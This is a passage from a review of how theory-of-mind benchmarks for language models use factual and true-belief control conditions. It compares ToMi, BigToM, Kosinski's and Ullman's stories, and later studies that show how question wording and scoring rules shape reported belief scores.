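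A low reality score can also come from the form of the answer. Sclar and colleagues' SymbolicToM method records what each character knows. For a belief question, it gives the model only the sentences that the character knows about and asks where the object is. With SymbolicToM, Flan-T5-XXL's first-order false-belief score rose from 67% to 95%, while its reality score fell from 63% to 13%. The researchers found that the model tended to name a room when the shortened story mentioned only one container. The smaller Flan-T5-XL also lost accuracy on reality questions, but it scored 96% once they removed the word "really" from the question. These models had not lost track of the object, so it would have been a mistake to discard their belief answers because of their reality scores.

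GPT-3.5 scored 2% and 9% on second-order questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two containers. It may have replied that the text did not give enough information, as it often did on a related set of stories.

### What goes into an overall score

Researchers who report a single ToMi score do not all count the same questions. A model can score higher without understanding belief when control questions count for more of the total. The last column of the next table gives the overall score that a model would get by answering every control question correctly and guessing between two containers on every belief question.

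| Way of counting | Share of control questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-bAbI, four question types equally | 1/2 | 75% |
| ToMi, six questions per story | 1/3 | 67% |
| Sap and colleagues' 1,861 questions together | 28% | 64% |
| ToMi, ten question types equally | 1/5 | 60% |

Sap and colleagues avoided the problem in their main result, GPT-3's 60%, which covers only belief questions. In their 2023 addition, two of the GPT-3.5 models scored 17 and 19 points higher than GPT-3 on all the questions together, but they improved only on the factual ones. Similarly, the memory network that Le and colleagues trained averaged 77.2% over all the questions in ToMi but 67.7% over the belief questions, and it answered fewer than one in five of the false-belief questions correctly.

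The ten types in the last row come from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which split each of ToMi's four belief questions into a true-belief and a false-belief type, added the two controls, and drew 100 questions at random from each type. It reported an average over all ten types and another over the false-belief questions. *TIMETOM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated these scores and added averages for first-order and second-order questions. Together, these figures are enough to calculate separate scores for the controls and the true-belief questions.

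| Model, no examples | All ten types | Controls | All belief questions | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 100% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.6% | 100% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama-2-13b | 51.0% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama-2-7b | 44.5% | 64.5% | 39.5% | 50.8% | 28.3% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had similar overall scores but made very different errors. GPT-4 usually gave the object's real location whether or not the character knew it, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was only somewhat better than chance whether the character's belief was true or false. The two Llama models often declined to answer, which Wilf and colleagues give as one reason a model can score below 50%.

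It would help to know whether the Llama models got belief questions wrong on the same stories where they got control questions wrong. Drawing each type of question at random breaks up the sets of six questions, so one cannot apply the usual rule of discarding a story after a wrong control answer.

GPT-4's belief scores also depended on the question format. Sclar and colleagues had the model write its own answer, and it averaged 59.5% on true-belief questions and 68.5% on false-belief ones. Wilf and colleagues, who also used corrected stories, gave it the two containers as options, and it scored 90.8% on true-belief questions and 25.5% on false-belief ones. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 answered every control question correctly in both studies, so the control scores did not reflect the large difference in its belief scores.

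Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had a similar effect. Its false-belief score rose from 25.5% to 74.3%, its true-belief score fell from 90.8% to 61.8%, and its control scores stayed at 100%. The overall score rose by only eight points because the loss on true-belief questions offset most of the gain on false-belief questions.

Hou and colleagues got the best of these results with TimeToM, a method in which the model numbers the events in the story, lists the ones each character knows about, and answers from that list. With it, GPT-4 scored 96% overall, with 98.8% on false belief, 91.3% on true belief and 100% on the control questions. Because a model from 2023 already scores this high, ToMi leaves little room to tell newer models apart if they use the same method.

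With the smaller models, part of the improvement came from the control questions, which don't test beliefs. TimeToM raised Llama-2-7b's overall score by 19.8 points, from 44.5% to 64.3%. The model's accuracy on the control questions rose from 64.5% to 93%, which accounts for 5.7 of those points.

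## Control conditions in BigToM and in altered Sally-Anne stories

ToMi includes reality and memory questions about each story. In 2023, several researchers instead kept the belief question and changed the story. In one kind of changed story, the character finds out what happened, and in another, nothing relevant happens. Unlike reality and memory questions, these changes reveal whether a model names the first location whenever a question mentions a person. But if a model fails a changed story and the researcher has asked nothing else about it, it is hard to tell why the model failed.

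The models in this section date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are history and do not describe current systems.

### The BigToM template

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a set of 5,000 test items built from a causal template. The template lists the parts of a story and how each part leads to the next. A character's perception leads to a belief, and the belief and a desire together lead to an action. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing one sentence for each part. One of the stories is about Dalia, a photographer setting up for a wedding.

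| Part | Dalia's story |
|---|---|
| Desire | She wants to take good photos |
| First perception | The camera lens looks clean |
| Initial belief | She believes that the lens is clean |
| Event | While she is away, a child leaves fingerprints on the lens |
| Perception of the event | She notices the fingerprints, or she does not |
| Action | She cleans the lens, or she starts the photoshoot |

By leaving sentences in or out, Gandhi and colleagues got three kinds of question from each template.

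| Question | What the model reads after the event | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Whether Dalia notices the fingerprints | Whether she thinks the lens is clean |
| Forward action | Whether Dalia notices the fingerprints | What she will do |
| Backward belief | What Dalia does next | Whether she thinks the lens is clean |

Each kind of question has a true-belief and a false-belief version. For the two forward questions, the versions differ only in the sentence about whether Dalia notices the fingerprints, while for the backward question they differ in what she does. If she starts the photoshoot without cleaning the lens, she presumably thinks it is clean.

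The story can also state Dalia's initial belief or leave the model to infer it, and an unrelated event can replace the relevant one. In a story about a barista called Noor, a coworker swaps the oat milk in her pitcher for almond milk. In the control version, a musician starts playing instead. The milk stays the same, so Noor's belief about it should not change, whether or not she notices the music.

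Three kinds of question, each with three two-way choices, make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of a story. A 25th version ends after the first perception, with a question about what the character believes at that point. The 200 templates, with 25 versions each, give the 5,000 items.

The unrelated event rules out a shortcut that would pass both of the other versions.

| Strategy | She notices the fingerprints (answer: dirty) | She misses the fingerprints (answer: clean) | An unrelated event (answer: clean) |
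|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the current state | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Always name the initial state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Assume that noticing anything changes her mind | Pass | Pass | Fail if she notices it |
| Track what she noticed about the lens | Pass | Pass | Pass |

But the unrelated-event version is easy to pass when one of the two answer choices refers to something that never happened. In a story about a baker called Naveen, the choice is between an oven at the right temperature and one that has cooled down in a power outage. The only event in the story is a street musician's performance, so a model can reject the second answer because there was no outage.

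### True-belief stories in place of reality questions

In BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues ask no plain reality or memory questions, such as whether the lens is dirty or whether it was clean at the start. The template's questions are all about the character's beliefs, desires and actions. The 25th version comes closest to a memory question, because Dalia's first belief matches the first state of the lens. Even the weakest models did well on it. LLaMA-65B, an early model from Meta, scored 92%, and GPT-4 scored 99%.

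The true-belief version serves the same purpose as the reality question. Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. A model that overlooked the fingerprints would answer the false-belief question correctly by accident. Le and colleagues gave a similar reason for requiring a correct reality answer in ToMi.

A correct true-belief answer is good evidence that the model registered the event, since the correct answer is that Dalia now thinks the lens is dirty. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the fingerprints, or it may have registered them and still attributed her old belief to her. A reality question would help separate these explanations.

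Adding a control question would be easy for most of the stories, though a memory question would not always work. In one story, a pearl diver called Mei believes that an oyster contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, and there is no pearl inside. The template calls for an event that changes the object's state, but this oyster was presumably empty from the start, so "Did it contain a pearl at the beginning?" would have the same answer as the reality question.

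Gandhi and colleagues criticise ToMi for lacking control conditions, which they say makes it difficult to identify where models go wrong. ToMi does have two control questions and true-belief stories. Gandhi and colleagues do not discuss those questions or expand on the remark, but they probably mean that ToMi lacks matched versions of the same story. ToMi's generator varies the people, objects and order of events, so a true-belief story and a false-belief story can differ in many ways. In BigToM's forward questions they differ in one sentence, so if the answer changes, that sentence is the reason. ToMi also has no equivalent of the musician.

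Of the two designs, therefore, only ToMi has questions that can show directly that a model has lost track of an object, and only BigToM has matched stories that can show which piece of information changed the model's answer.

### BigToM scores by condition

The next table gives scores for the stories that state the character's initial belief, with no solved examples in the prompt. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right. A model that guessed at random between the two answers would score 50% on each version and 25% on both.

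| Model | Belief: true | Belief: false | Belief: both | Action: true | Action: false | Action: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 43% | 72% | 41% | 76% | 52% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 27% | 98% | 25% | 96% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35% | 95% | 31% | 97% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 1.3 | 62% | 97% | 59% | 99% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 94% | 52% | 96% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 99% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 90% |

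Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 do equally well on the forward-belief question in false-belief stories, but text-davinci-003 does worse in true-belief stories. In nearly three-quarters of those, it gave the character's initial belief even though the character had seen the change. This was largely due to the sentence stating the initial belief. Without that sentence, the model's true-belief score rose from 27% to 82%.

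The action scores suggest that text-davinci-003 had usually registered the change. When asked what the character would do, it chose the action that suited the new state in 96% of true-belief stories and in most false-belief stories, where that action was wrong. A general preference for such actions doesn't explain this, because it chose the other action more than 90% of the time when the event was unrelated. So its action answers tended to follow the new state, even though it tended to name the old state when asked what the character believed. The pooled studies of children showed no such difference between asking what a character thinks and asking where the character will look.

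GPT-3.5-Turbo and the two Claude models show the same pattern to varying degrees. A researcher who asked only about belief would conclude that these models have trouble updating beliefs, and one who asked only about action would conclude that they have a reality bias.

With one solved example, Claude 1.3's false-belief score on the action question rose from 43% to 98%. The example was a false-belief story, so it could have taught the model to favour the old state, but the true-belief score fell only from 99% to 96%. Gandhi and colleagues consider the one-example test the fairer comparison with people, who also saw an example first.

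Backward belief was also the hardest question for people, probably because the reader can't be sure whether the character found out about the event. The 20 participants got 82% of the true-belief stories and 72% of the false-belief stories right. GPT-4 scored 62% and 77%, and got both versions right for only 40% of stories. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 10% and 92%, so it gave the initial belief almost every time.

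In the stories with an unrelated event, all models except LLaMA-65B scored about 99% on both kinds of belief question. They scored a little lower on questions about actions (GPT-3.5-Turbo got about 86%). These high scores are weak evidence that the models can infer beliefs, because the wrong answer in these stories can refer to something that never happened.

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also scored highest on them, so its advantage might have come from having written them. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 fill in 30 templates and tested both models on the resulting stories. GPT-4 scored 86%, almost the same as on its own stories, while Claude 2 scored 68%. A model can apparently write a story from a template and still fail questions about it.

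### Kosinski's 40 tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), used altered stories and asked a reality question about each one. Half of his 40 tasks resemble the Sally-Anne story. The other half use the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer devised in 1987. In that task, a container has a misleading label, and the question is what someone who has read only the label will think is inside.

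Each task has one false-belief story and three true-belief stories. The table shows them for one task of each type.

| Story | A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | A cat that Mark moves from a basket to a box |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label and does not look inside | John is away when Mark moves the cat |
| True belief | Sam looks inside, then reads the label | John is there when Mark moves the cat |
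| True belief | A cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | Mark phones John to tell him, and John believes it |
| True belief | The label says "popcorn" | Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the basket |

Kosinski then reversed each of the four stories by swapping the contents and the label, or the two locations, for a total of eight stories. After each story, the model completed two prompts, which were unfinished sentences. One was a reality question that tested comprehension. It was "She can clearly see that it is full of" for the bag and "The cat jumps out of the" for the cat. The other prompt tested belief, for example "John will look for the cat in the". There was no memory question.

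A model was counted as solving a task only if it got all 16 prompts right. This rule is much stricter than an average score, as the next table shows for several ways of answering.

| Respondent | Prompts right, on average | Chance of solving a task |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two answers every time | 8 of 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Knows the facts and guesses about beliefs | 12 of 16 | 1 in 256 |
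| Knows the facts and always gives the label or first location as the belief | 12 of 16 | 0 |
| Always names the real contents or location | 14 of 16 | 0 |
| Has a 90% chance on each prompt | 14.4 of 16 | 19% |

A respondent with a complete reality bias gets 14 of the 16 prompts right, because six of the eight stories are true-belief stories and every comprehension prompt asks about reality. Averaging the prompts would give that respondent a score of 88%, but under Kosinski's rule it solves no tasks.

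The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the others). Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each solved 20%, and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds in the pooled studies, though those children did not have to get 16 answers right to pass.

An earlier version of Kosinski's battery had only the false-belief stories and their reversed copies, and text-davinci-003 solved 90% of those tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the true-belief stories. The two changes together lowered GPT-4's score from 95% to 75%.

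Kosinski takes the larger drop as a sign that some of the older model's success came from superficial patterns in the text. That may be right, but the stricter rule would have lowered the score anyway. A task has four prompts without the true-belief stories and 16 with them. If every prompt is equally hard and errors are independent, a model that solves 60% of four-prompt tasks should solve 0.6^4, or about 13%, of 16-prompt tasks. Text-davinci-003 solved 20%. Errors within a task are probably correlated, so this calculation is rough, but the fall from 60% to 20% does not by itself show that the true-belief stories were harder.

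Kosinski reports only the tasks solved, so a model that failed a task may have misjudged Sam's belief or got the contents of the bag wrong. Separate scores for the comprehension, false-belief and true-belief prompts would show which. The results are clearer for the two tasks he describes in full, about the popcorn and the cat. GPT-4 completed the comprehension prompt correctly at least 99.7% of the time in every version he shows. Its lowest score on a belief prompt was 88.5%, for the story in which Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label.

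### The transparent bag

Kosinski added true-belief stories after other researchers had criticised his first version. The best-known criticism came from Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made four small changes to each of two stories, the popcorn story and the cat story, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. He then measured the probabilities that GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) assigned to the possible completions.

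Each story had two belief prompts. One used "believes" or "thinks". The other was less direct, saying either that Sam was delighted with the bag because "she loves eating" something or that John "will look for the cat" somewhere. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer, which is either the bag's label or the cat's first location.

| Change to the story | "Believes" or "thinks" | Indirect prompt |
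|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

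Ullman's paper gives a result on a factual question only for the unaltered popcorn story, where GPT-3.5 completed "She can clearly see that it is full of" with "popcorn" 100% of the time. That figure comes from the first version of Kosinski's paper. Ullman asked no reality or memory questions about the eight altered stories, so the idea that GPT-3.5 could still identify what was in the transparent bag is reasonable but only a guess.

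Even if correct, that guess would not explain the failure. The altered story opens by stating that the bag is full of popcorn, so a correct reality answer would show little more than that the model had read the first sentence. It would not show whether the model inferred that Sam could see the popcorn, which a perception question, such as "Can Sam see what is in the bag?", would test.

GPT-3.5's errors here are also the opposite of what a reality bias would produce. In nearly all of these stories the character should know the truth, so a model that always named the real contents or location would do very well. The exception is the story in which Sam can't read and so has no good reason to believe anything about the contents. The altered stories therefore reveal a habit of assuming that the character is wrong, but only the original false-belief story can reveal a reality bias.

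Ullman kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the story where Mark has phoned him, so a reader could think the story contradicts itself. The scores also depend on trivial details of the text. A double space before one sentence of the transparent-bag story changed the model's preferred answer to the indirect prompt from popcorn to chocolate, and Ullman corrected an earlier version of his paper because of this.

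Ullman and Kosinski disagree about how much eight failures matter. Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261. Its average of over 99% would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it never learned to multiply. Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how often the model fails, and that errors about transparent containers may come from not understanding transparency. Ullman's examples are enough to show that the model's method was not general, but Kosinski is right that estimating a failure rate would take more stories.

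Shapira and colleagues wrote more altered stories, up to four for each of Kosinski's originals. In the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original false-belief version and 0% when the containers were transparent. The older text-davinci-002 answered 66.7% correctly with transparent containers. Each story also had a reality question, but the scores for each type of change cover only the two belief questions.

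They suggest that newer models have learned to follow instructions helpfully and so may assume that every detail matters, including a label the character can ignore. This resembles one explanation of why older children fail true-belief questions that seem too easy.

### Spelling out the missing step

A story about a transparent container leaves out several steps that a reader has to infer to answer correctly. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) added these steps to the text one at a time. If a model fails because it misses a step, stating that step should fix the answer.

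They used 14 stories like the one about the bag. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They collected 20 answers per story from each model and varied which food was the real one.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
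| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | – | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

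Guessing would score 50%, so both models were choosing the label most of the time. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference, which is evidence against Kosinski's suggestion that the models failed to understand transparency. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 improved most when told that she recognized the contents.

The last two rows test other explanations for that improvement. The extra sentence might have helped by moving the label further from the question, or the word "recognizes" might have helped by drawing attention to Anna's mind. But adding "recognizes what it says" does both, and it raised GPT-4's score by only seven points. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had not inferred that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it.

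This finding partly supports both sides. One relevant phrase changed GPT-4's answer, so the model was not just matching the story to a familiar false-belief test. But a story in which Anna recognizes the ice cream comes close to stating what she believes. As Pi and colleagues point out, the step from looking to knowing is arguably part of theory of mind, so a model that needs the story to supply that step arguably lacks part of theory of mind as well as a fact about plastic.

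Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that GPT-4 stopped making these errors once the story stated that the character could see through the object, though they give no score. The results may differ because their sentence was about the character, while the sentences that had no effect in Pi's study were about the container. The two teams also used different releases of GPT-4.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on these systems, attributes the errors to language models never having seen a transparent bag, and cites the improvement from spelling out what transparency implies. The scores in the table support a narrower claim, since the sentences about seeing through the container did not help. Pi and colleagues also note that people did rather poorly on the transparent version in an earlier study. Failures on it therefore do not always show a difference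 between models and humans.

### Asking who saw what

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models directly what each character had perceived. Reality and memory questions do not test whether a model can identify this.

They used 600 ToMi stories, as corrected by Sclar and colleagues, and FANToM, a set of conversations in which people come and go. For every sentence, the model had to list the characters who perceived it. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, got on average 78% of these lists right for ToMi and 93% for FANToM. Most of them listed the perceivers about equally well in true-belief and false-belief stories, but answered the belief questions much less accurately when the belief was false.

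An average of 78% leaves some doubt about ToMi, because the answer to a false-belief question depends mainly on the sentence in which somebody moves the object. A model could get that sentence wrong and most of the others right.

Jung and colleagues addressed that doubt with a second test, in which they gave the models the correct list of perceivers for every sentence and then asked the belief questions. The models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and the lists hardly improved their false-belief scores. The models' errors therefore cannot be explained only by a failure to work out who saw the move. They also had trouble inferring a character's beliefs from what the character saw, much as GPT-4 did with the transparent container.

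GPT-4's results on BigToM seem to conflict with Jung's finding. GPT-4 could read in the story whether the character noticed the event, and it answered 99% of the forward questions about false beliefs correctly. But BigToM gives that information in one plain sentence, usually just before the question. In ToMi, the model had to pick out the relevant entries from a list covering the whole story, and half of the questions were about second-order beliefs. The weaker models' results on BigToM fit Jung's finding better, because those models often chose the wrong action for a character who had plainly missed the event.

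Jung and colleagues then used a simple program for the step that gave the models trouble. The model lists who perceived the event in each sentence, the program deletes the sentences about events the character missed, and the model answers from the rest, as in SymbolicToM. False-belief scores rose considerably on both sets. But the deletion also removes the move that Sally missed. In the remaining text the marble is still in the basket, so the model can answer the belief question as if it were a reality question.

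## Recent studies that score factual and belief questions side by side

Researchers who used BigToM and the altered Sally-Anne stories seldom checked whether the model knew the facts of the story. Several newer studies include both factual and belief questions, though some cover only open-weight models. The newest commercial models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the scores below do not cover the leading models of 2026.

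### Where the wine is and who put it there

Researchers have reused the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote in 2022. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model has to supply the location. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out.

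Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used these passages to find out when during training a model learns to answer each kind of question. They tested published copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. They also added four factual sentences for the model to complete after each passage, 768 in all. The table gives their examples, from a story about a shovel, with the results for OLMo 2 13B, which did best of these models on the belief questions.

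| Sentence to complete | Right answer | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| "At the start of the story, John put the shovel in the" | First location | Better than on belief |
| "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" | Current location | Better than on belief |
| "The person who moved the shovel to the van was" | The character who moved it | Better than on belief |
| "The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was" | John | Tended to name the other character |

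The model's accuracy on the two location questions generally rose earlier in training than its accuracy on the belief questions, and it ended higher. This order would be expected if a model has to track an object before it can track what people believe about it, but it would also appear if the location questions were simply easier and the two abilities were unrelated.

A shortcut cannot easily explain the location results, because the two questions have different answers and the order of the locations varies across passages.

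The results on who did what are less impressive than the third row suggests. OLMo 2 13B tended to name the character who moved the object, whichever of the two questions it was given. A model that always does this gets one question right and the other wrong without using any information about either. The two sentences also use different verbs, but the bias remained when Rivière and colleagues tried a matched pair, "The person who put the book in the box was" and "The person who put the book in the basket was".

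This gap is strange because the model often gets David's belief right, and that belief depends on David having put the wine in the garage and not having seen it moved. Rivière and colleagues call the model's picture of the story incoherent. It is also possible that the model encodes who put the wine in the garage but gives the other name when it has to produce one. Similarly, the small model that Steele and colleagues tested could produce the right colour and still choose the wrong one.

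Rivière and colleagues then replaced David's name with Marta's in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so the fridge is the right answer in every version of the story. But OLMo 2 13B on average gave the garage the higher probability after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The only other model to do so was the smallest Pythia, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. OLMo 2 13B also favoured the garage more strongly in stories where David had missed the move, although the question was not about David. In a regression on the model's answers, the word "thinks" changed the odds between the two places about ninefold, and whether David knew about the move changed them by a factor of about 2.5.

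Ullman's 2023 results show an early sign of the same problem. GPT-3.5 was more likely to answer wrongly after "thinks" or "believes" than after the indirect prompt in all eight of his altered stories, including the one that asks about Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

### The word "thinks"

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages and compared the two wordings. It reports how often each model was right. The next table converts the figures for OLMo 2, at the end of its main training on text, into how often the model named the first location. That answer is right if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

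| Model and wording | David missed the move | David saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 1B, "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| 7B, "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 7B, "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

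With the word "thinks", the 13B model scored 94% on the false-belief stories, but it also named the garage in 81% of the stories in which David had watched the wine go into the fridge. A researcher who used only the false-belief stories and this wording would conclude that the model understands false belief very well. With the other wording, its false-belief score fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, while the difference between the two conditions grew to 44 points. What David saw therefore influenced the answer more when the false-belief score was lower.

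OLMo 2 13B does better on the location questions than on the belief questions. The 81% is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the model naming the garage because it failed to track the wine's move to the fridge.

A more likely reason is the meaning of the verb. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that Bo went, while "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" leaves this open. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would normally choose "knows", so choosing "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. A model trained on a lot of text where "thinks" introduces doubtful or mistaken beliefs could learn to expect a mistake after the word, even when the story rules one out.

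*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* compared its 41 models with 613 people who completed the same passages. The people were also more likely to name the first location after "thinks", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the models' range. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. People were right 82.7% of the time, and the best models 74.5%. The effect of "thinks" was larger in bigger models on average, so it will not necessarily disappear as models improve.

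Late in OLMo 2 13B's training, its accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" rose suddenly, and at the same moments its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell. In both cases, the model was naming the first location more often. Some of its apparent progress on false belief may therefore be a general shift towards the first location, which researchers can detect only by including a true-belief condition.

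Further training changes the effect but does not remove it. Across the models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better on false-belief stories with the action wording. Versions trained to reason did worse on those stories, which widened the gap between the two wordings.

To check that the word itself drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They recorded the activity on pairs of passages that differed only in the wording and averaged the difference. They then added or subtracted this average while the model read passages from a scenario left out of the calculation. Adding it to a passage with "goes to get" made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as if the passage had said "thinks". Subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" improved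 the answers.

The experiment is good evidence that the model represents the wording and that this representation affects its choice of location. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not ask where the wine was during the interference, so one cannot tell whether the interference changed only the answer about David or also the model's representation of where the wine was. They suggest factual questions as a further test.

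### Check questions that people fail

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 54 open-weight models from 23 families through text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared them with people in earlier experiments. The false-belief stories come from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024). Each model wrote its own answers, and the comparison group was 49 people.

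| Question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| True-belief stories | 89.2% | 98.8% |
| Check questions | 29.6% | 67.3% |

Under the usual exclusion rule, a score of 29.6% would leave few belief answers worth interpreting. But the adults' scores in the right-hand column give reason to doubt that these are ordinary control questions. Young children answered 98% of the control questions correctly in the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled. It would be very surprising if adults knew where a character would look 98% of the time but knew where the object was only 67% of the time.

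Models did much worse than people on the check questions, but this does not show that they had lost track of the objects. The questions may concern a detail that readers tend to overlook, or the scoring may reject reasonable answers. Hou and colleagues report the scores but not the content of the questions. Until the wording and marking scheme are known, the 38-point gap should not count for or against the belief scores.

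The belief scores depended on how the researchers presented the stories. Average accuracy on the main questions ranged from 77.8% to 87.7%, and the number of models with a perfect score ranged from 16 to 34. The average also combines tiny models with fairly large ones. Of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, only two scored below the human average on false-belief stories, but they scored low enough to pull the group's average about eight points below the human one.

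Failed checks can also affect the human scores in a comparison. The 82.7% for people on the wine story and its companions comes from an online experiment that Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) describe in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Each participant earned a dollar for reading one passage and completing its last sentence on a new page. Participants then answered a memory question about where the object was at the start and a reality question about where it was at the end. Of the 1,156 participants, 513 got at least one of these questions wrong.

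Jones and colleagues excluded 513 participants, or 44% of the sample, and acknowledge that this could have inflated the human score. Wellman and colleagues would have left a result with so many exclusions out of their analysis.

The published model scores cover all the passages, including any for which the model would have got a location wrong. A fairer comparison would drop those passages for each model, just as the experiment dropped people, and report how many were left. People also had to remember the passage after turning the page, while a model can refer back to every word. Some of the 513 had probably understood a location when they read it but then forgotten it.

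### Facts in longer stories

The Sally-Anne story has few facts to remember. In a longer story with more characters, a belief question can be hard because the story is complicated or because the question is a long, nested sentence. A question like "Where was the marble in the beginning?" doesn't control for either difficulty, so the factual question has to be about as complicated as the belief question.

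Jones and colleagues included such a test in EPITOME, a collection of six tasks. The test has four stories, adapted from an earlier study of people. Each story contains a chain of seven mental states, such as Anne knowing that Bob believes that Charlie saw something, and a chain of seven ordinary relations, as in "Stephen has Biology with Megan's sister Lauren". At each level, the respondent chooses which of two continuations fits the story.

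GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) chose the correct answer to 73% of the mental questions, compared with about 85% for people. Its accuracy on these questions began to fall after the fourth level of nesting and was no better than chance beyond the fifth, while people stayed above chance at all seven levels. GPT-3's accuracy did not fall this way on the control questions, which also involved nested relations, so nesting alone does not explain its difficulty with the mental questions.

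That result has not held up for language models in general. *CogBattery* tested 54 models on the same items and found that the difference between mental and control questions changed direction from one level to another. The models' scores on the mental questions fell less steeply than people's as the levels rose, but without a consistent difference from the controls, this is not evidence that the models are better at nested beliefs.

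In another EPITOME task, Jones and colleagues used factual questions to select a comparison group. Participants read Ernest Hemingway's story "The End of Something", about a couple who break up, and answered five questions about what happened and eight about what the characters were thinking or feeling. GPT-3 answered all the factual questions correctly and scored 62% on the mental-state questions, while people averaged 83% and 46%. Jones and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with only the 55 people who also had a perfect factual score. These people averaged 57% on the mental-state questions, and GPT-3 ranked in the middle of the group. Better reading comprehension may therefore explain most of GPT-3's lead over the full sample on those questions.

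Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, matched facts and mental states by length. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about what the characters thought or felt and ten about facts, to be judged true or false. The statements come in five sizes. A factual statement of the largest size contains six simple claims, and the corresponding mental one involves six mental states. (Street and colleagues count the reader's own mind as the first of these, so what they call second order is first order in the Sally-Anne story.)

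| Respondent | Factual statements | Mental-state statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| PaLM | 59.6% | 59.3% | 0.3 points |
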